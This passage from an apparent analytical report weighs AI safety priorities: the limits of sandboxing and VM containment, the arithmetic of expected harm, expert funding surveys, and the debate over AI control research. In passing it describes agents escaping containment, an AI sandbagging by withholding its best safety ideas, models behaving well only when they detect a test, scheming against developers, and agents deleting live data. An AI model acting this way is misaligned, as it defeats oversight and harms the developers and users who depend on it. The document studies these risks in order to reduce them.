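For containment to make up for missing alignment, the task must also be possible without the dangerous access. An AI can repair a payment page without access to customer records, but it needs that access to move them. An AI that studies monitoring has to know how the monitors work, and one that tests training methods has to run code on powerful computers and alter models. According to Green, OpenAI's agents had administrator rights on one of the company's research clusters by 19 July. For some kinds of safety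 research, a developer would have to deliberately give an AI much of that access.

If an agent isn't aligned, its containment must withstand whatever hacking skill it has. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Withholding a password from the agent is a stronger limit than a virtual machine, although an agent that gets out of the machine might find the password elsewhere.

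Testing helps only if the test resembles real use. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. A trial with 100 agents would have about a 90% chance of no escapes. With 1,200 agents, as many as used the message board in July, the chance of at least one escape is 70%, and an agent that escaped could tell the others. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so 70% may be too high, but a small trial with no escapes is still weak evidence about a large deployment. Carlsmith adds that the testers need to be about as capable as the agent. If an escape would take five steps, the testers can safely try each step separately. Nobody can run a convincing test on an AI that is better at hacking than every available tester.

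Finally, containment can make up for missing alignment only if the harm would come through the agent's actions rather than its advice. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting a database table, but it can't stop an engineer from deleting it on the agent's recommendation. Code the agent writes is a mixed case, since it does nothing until somebody deploys it. An AI that does safety research produces only advice. If it reports that a dangerous model is safe and the model's developers believe it, they will release the model themselves.

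| Condition | Coding agent repairing a payment page | Coding agent moving customer records | AI doing safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can specify the harm | Yes for deleted records, no for insecure code | Mostly, as lost or altered records | Not for misleading results |
| The task doesn't need the dangerous access | Yes | No | Often not |
| The limits hold at the agent's level of skill | Probably, if it has no login for live data | Only for systems outside the task | Doubtful for the most capable models |
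| The harm comes through actions | Yes for deletion, no for flaws in its code | Yes | No |

The company can therefore ignore the coding agent's aims if it is worried about deleted records and the job is repairing a page. If it is worried about insecure code, or the job is moving the records, it has to rely on the agent to some extent. Reversibility helps when the agent moves the records, because the company can restore lost ones from a backup that the agent can't reach.

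An AI that does safety research fails most of the conditions, and *Putting up Bumpers* is aimed largely at such systems. Developers can help by giving it work that others can check, such as a proof a computer can verify or an experiment a second team can repeat. This protects them from false results, but a misaligned AI could still hold back its best ideas, and no sandbox can make it share them. Developers might then lose the trustworthy help that Carlsmith thinks they will need to contain more capable systems.

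## How developers, deployers and funders set priorities

A company that deploys a coding agent can change the agent's login within hours. Only the developer can retrain the model, and research on how to do that may depend on funding from a foundation or a government. All three might want safer agents and still have good reasons to spend additional money on different things.

### Who can change what

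Deployers usually buy access to a finished model. They decide which tasks to give the agent, what it can access, who checks its actions and how to recover from mistakes. They can also make the system around the model more reliable, for instance by keeping backups and testing the agent on samples of their own work. They influence alignment mainly by choosing which model to use. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and retrain them, but most companies probably couldn't align a model better than its developer did.

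A developer can work on alignment, containment, monitoring and reliability. Besides training the model, it can sell products with narrow permissions and monitoring on by default. It is also a deployer, because it runs its own unreleased models in training and testing. Customers cannot prevent incidents there, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Funders matter most where neither developers nor deployers have enough reason to pay. A deployer gains little from paying for a discovery that its competitors can use for free. A developer may not want to find out something inconvenient about its product. For example, developers may want to meet regulations by understating what a model can do, so they may invest too little in detecting harmful abilities that the model conceals (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*).

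Casper and Mindermann describe responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can make agents safe alone. PocketOS's hosting company, for example, could have required confirmation before a deletion.

### Choosing the next safeguard

The formula for expected harm shows how a deployer might choose. Suppose its agents do a million tasks a year and attempt something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. The safeguards miss 10% of those attempts, and each one they miss does $10,000 of damage:

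1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $100,000 a year

Halving any one of the four factors saves $50,000, so the company should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. The next halving saves only $25,000, because half of the expected harm has already gone. With invented prices, the choice might look like this:

| Measure, in order of cost | Yearly cost | Expected harm before and after | Saving |
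|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions, which halve the damage | $5,000 | $100,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 |
| A better monitor, which halves the attempts missed | $20,000 | $50,000 to $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A better-behaved model, which halves the attempts made | $40,000 | $25,000 to $12,500 | $12,500 |

The permissions and the monitor save more than they cost, but the model doesn't. If the company had considered the model first, it would have looked worth buying, because it would have cost $40,000 and saved $50,000. The value of a safeguard therefore depends on which others the company already has. The savings would be different if the same problem could make more than one of the measures fail.

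Halving the number of tasks would also save $50,000, but the company would lose the benefit of half a million tasks. It would do better to take a few unusually risky jobs, such as bulk deletions, away from the agent.

The developer does the same calculation on a larger scale. Suppose it has 1,000 customers like this one, all of which have already narrowed their permissions and improved their monitors. Training that halves the rate of harmful attempts would save each customer only $12,500, but the total savings would be $12.5 million. A $10 million training project would therefore be worthwhile, although no single customer would pay for it. The developer can recover the cost only if customers can tell that the new model behaves better, which gives it a reason to publish test results.

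### When a rare disaster outweighs everything else

The example so far assumes that every successful harmful attempt costs $10,000. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year that the company's agents cause a $10 billion disaster. That adds $1 million to the expected yearly harm, ten times the amount from all ordinary failures. Halving the chance of disaster would save $500,000 a year, while halving any factor in the ordinary failures would save only $50,000.

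The measures that best prevent ordinary failures may do little to prevent a disaster. For example, greater reliability prevents mistakes, but it could make a disaster more likely if the cause would be an agent pursuing a harmful goal.

A company also has little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth. If it is worth $20 million, its owners can't lose more than that, so the disaster adds only $2,000 a year to their expected loss. The other $998,000 a year falls on everybody else. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's call for legal liability, but liability has a limit, since a court can't collect $10 billion from a company worth $20 million.

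Nobody can measure a chance this small from a company's own records. At one in 100,000, the disaster would add $100,000 to the expected harm, as much as ordinary failures do. At one in a million, it would add only $10,000, and the company could reasonably concentrate on everyday mistakes. A century without a disaster would be unsurprising in all of these cases. People who disagree about priorities may therefore agree about all the available data and differ only in their estimate of that chance.

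Google DeepMind's overall plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, shows what a developer's priorities look like when it considers only severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. The plan covers AI that can match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which its authors thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. They divide the risks into four groups:

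- Misuse: a user deliberately has the AI do harm.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend.
- Mistakes: the AI does harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault.

The plan deals with misuse and misalignment. It has two lines of defence against misalignment: DeepMind would try to train an aligned model, and it would also restrict and monitor the model, like an employee who might be disloyal, in case the training failed. Because powerful AI could arrive soon, the researchers prefer methods they can quickly add to existing ways of training and running models. They also assume that abilities will grow without very large jumps, so they can test each method on one generation of models before relying on it for the next. They leave new risks from superintelligence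 for later work.

They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They recommend more capable models, staged releases, software that checks whether an action is safe, and keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes situations.

This is reasonable for a plan about severe harm, but the last three recommendations depend heavily on deployers. The Replit and PocketOS agents both had access to live data without an effective check on deletion. If deployers are equally careless with a power grid, a mistake could do severe harm. Hägele and colleagues also expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents, which is another reason not to neglect mistakes. Deployers shouldn't copy DeepMind's priorities, since mistakes may cause most of their losses.

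### What 53 experts would fund

O'Brien and colleagues, three of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, asked experts which technical research would do most to prevent severe harm. They listed 105 research areas and asked respondents to rate those they knew about, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage.
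- Tractability: an extra $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two averages to give each area a promise score out of 25. The areas below come from their results, but they used different categories, so the first column is only an approximate match. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Kind of work | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
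|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Containment and monitoring | Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Containment | Judging which tools are safe to give an agent | 4.11 (9) | 3.89 (9) | 15.99 |
| Containment | Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 |
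| Alignment | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| Alignment | Debate between AIs | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| Alignment | Iterated amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| Alignment | Training on AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |
| Reliability | Measuring a model's uncertainty | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 |

Monitoring agents ranked fourth overall. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models get larger ranked first, with a score of 21.25, and most of the other leading areas were tests for dangerous abilities. Neither alignment nor containment scored clearly higher than the other, because scores vary more within each than between them. Iterated amplification, which Dung and Mai recommend for public funding, scored well on importance but less well on tractability.

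Some areas scored much higher for importance than for tractability. Access control had the largest gap, at 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. In this survey it mostly meant protecting a model from theft, not limiting what an agent can reach. The security of hardware and software supply chains scored 4.57 and 3.00. Understanding the mechanisms by which language models reason scored 5.00 and 3.50, and drawing out knowledge that a model has but doesn't report scored 4.25 and 3.25. Work with a low tractability score can still be worth funding, since the score may only mean that $10 million is too little. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments pay for larger and longer programmes in these areas.

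The rankings are much less certain than the decimals suggest. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, which is 10.3% (O'Brien and colleagues give 10.6%). They made 546 assessments, or about five per area, and 29 areas had too few ratings to rank at all. One person can therefore change the order considerably:

- Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to sixth.
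- Four people rated the tractability of access control. If one had rated it two points higher, it would have risen from 44th to 26th.
- Nine people rated the monitoring of agents. If one had scored its importance two points lower, it would have dropped only from fourth to fifth.

The score for monitoring is also more trustworthy because the raters largely agreed. But people chose which areas to rate, so many may have rated their own field, and someone who works on monitoring agents probably thinks the work matters and could use another $10 million. The survey also closed in March 2025, before the incidents that led Kapoor and Narayanan to call for more investment in control.

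A high score doesn't show that an area lacks money, either. The tractability statement was about extra funding, which partly accounts for what others already spend, but respondents didn't rate neglect separately. Tests of AI abilities scored very highly in the survey and had already received large grants. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of how well agents do consequential real-world tasks. In 2025 it also planned to spend $40 million across 21 research topics, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

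### Counting effort and neglect

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, included neglect in their calculation. The project was a collaboration between Irregular, an AI security company, and the research institute RAND. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts estimated the effort that each would take. The researchers then searched for existing work and calculated

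cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

If nine projects already pursue a goal, this formula credits a tenth with a tenth of the benefit. This is crude, because the tenth project might add nothing or supply something essential that the others lack, and because a small team counts as much as a large laboratory. But it prevents a funder from choosing an important problem that many others already work on without considering what its own money would add.

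Gekker and colleagues also converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. A top rating counts ten times as much as the one below it. In the IAPS survey, a top rating counts only a quarter more, so an area that could prevent a thousand times as much harm as another can't score anywhere near a thousand times as high.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
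|---|---|---|
| Rules and software for agents' permissions | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Proofs that an AI can't take specific harmful actions | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| A framework for managing the risks of agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Studies of how an AI might attack the systems it runs on | 29.13 | 0.65 |
| Specifications for expert security testing | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public collection of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

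The projects' order by importance is almost the reverse of their order by cost-effectiveness. The collection of guidance came first for cost-effectiveness because it would be easy to set up and little like it existed, but the experts considered it far less important than most of the others. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise notes that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. A funder with a small budget could start with the cheap projects, but a government that did only those would not address the most important problems.

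The low score for permissions is compatible with the advice that a company can set up a read-only login in minutes, because the two concern very different projects. The advice covers one company restricting one agent on one database. Gekker and colleagues have in mind rules and software that would work across many organisations, for agents that may exist for only a few minutes and pass work to one another. Existing permission systems assume a person with a stable job and fairly predictable habits. They also often rely on a second person to approve a sensitive action, which gives less protection when both the requester and the reviewer are AI models with similar blind spots. Deployers can handle the easy cases themselves, but someone else has to pay for the common standards.

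A single rating can also change the ranking. At most 14 people rated each project, so one person changing a 5 to a 4 lowers its importance score by at least 6.4 points. That would move permissions from third place to fifth or lower. Gekker and colleagues also disclose conflicts of interest. Irregular sells security audits and expert testing, which had the second- and third-highest scores for cost-effectiveness. The outside experts rated importance and effort, but Irregular's researchers helped design the process. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with the conflicts in mind.

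The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Casper and Mindermann helped to write, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It lists priorities without scoring them. For agents used in business, the priorities include sandboxes, real-time monitoring, protection against prompt injection, and tests that better predict reliability in real use. For the most advanced systems, they include checking that AIs that supervise other AIs are trustworthy. Since the 2025 edition, the contributors have added a fourth main research area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because attempts at prevention have not been enough.

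A companion report on managing agents lists ten principles, including least privilege, records that others can audit, and the ability to interrupt an agent. None of the ten is about giving the model the right aims. This makes sense because the advice is largely for organisations that deploy agents, and they can follow most of it without retraining anything. The main report covers alignment as a research problem, so its absence from the ten principles doesn't mean the contributors think it unimportant.

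Casper and Mindermann describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting agents. A developer loses sales when its agent keeps making mistakes, so it has a strong commercial reason to improve reliability even without outside funding. It has less reason to study failures that customers rarely see, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. A charity that wants its money to make a difference should therefore usually prefer to fund research on these less visible failures, even if users complain much more about unreliable agents.

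Casper and Mindermann believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use these methods. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise think that companies have neglected known methods of control. If they are right, funding tools, audits or staff training could prevent more harm than funding another new technique.

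### Whether control research aims at the wrong danger

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) challenges funding for AI control, arguing that it deals with a small part of the danger. Control research mainly tries to stop the first AIs that could transform research from deliberately deceiving or sabotaging their developers. Wentworth expects those AIs to be roughly as capable as people, and thinks catastrophe is much more likely to come from the superintelligence that follows.

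On this view, the early AI's most important job is to work out how to align its successor. It could fail at this without any bad intent. Wentworth's typical disaster goes as follows:

1. A developer asks its AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence.
2. The AI produces "slop", work that looks convincing but is wrong.
3. The developer's researchers don't notice, because such work is hard to check and nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test it.
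4. The developer believes that it has the answer and builds the superintelligence.

Perfect containment wouldn't help here, because the AI never tries to escape or deceive anyone. Confirming that the AI is honest wouldn't help either, since an honest AI can still be wrong. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal might only produce more arguments that sound good. Wentworth accepts that early AIs may have a 2% to 20% chance of successfully scheming against their developers, but doesn't think such scheming accounts for most of the risk.

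Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who also co-wrote the security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, replied that these are real limits of control research but don't justify giving it less than about 20% of AI safety effort. An early AI that escaped, or sabotaged research on a large scale, would make every later problem harder. Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of a deceptive AI as part of control. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their main disagreement but hadn't settled it. Wentworth expects deception by early AIs to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

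A commenter on Wentworth's essay put numbers on the argument. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving early AI and then a 1% chance of surviving superintelligence, and that each extra billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving one of the two stages.

| Extra spending | Survives early AI | Survives superintelligence | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
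| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |
| $1 billion on each | 95% | 2% | 1.90% |

The commenter concluded that alignment and control are both worth funding, because even a small increase in humanity's chance of survival is worth far more than a billion dollars. That is correct if there is enough money for both. But with only one billion to spend, alignment increases the chance of survival by 18 times as much as control does, so these numbers support Wentworth more than the commenter suggests.

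Different starting numbers reverse the result. If the chance of survival is 50% for early AI and 90% for superintelligence, the chance of surviving both is 45%. Doubling the odds of surviving early AI raises it to 60%, while doubling the odds of surviving superintelligence raises it only to about 47%. Under this rule, the next billion should always go to the stage humanity is less likely to survive. The calculation assumes that a billion dollars buys as much progress in one field as in the other, and that success at the first stage doesn't affect the second. Shlegeris questions the second assumption in his reply, since an escaped AI could force developers to build a superintelligence sooner or with less care.

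A funder who agrees with Wentworth shouldn't simply move money from control to anything labelled alignment, because Wentworth doubts that most current alignment methods will carry over to much more capable systems either. If the main danger is convincing but mistaken research, the case for finding better ways to check what AIs produce is stronger. Casper and Mindermann report that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight, so the problem is already partly here. Shlegeris also wants more work on getting useful research from AIs that aren't deceptive, but doesn't count it as control. A funder could support this work without first deciding whether Wentworth or Shlegeris is right about scheming.
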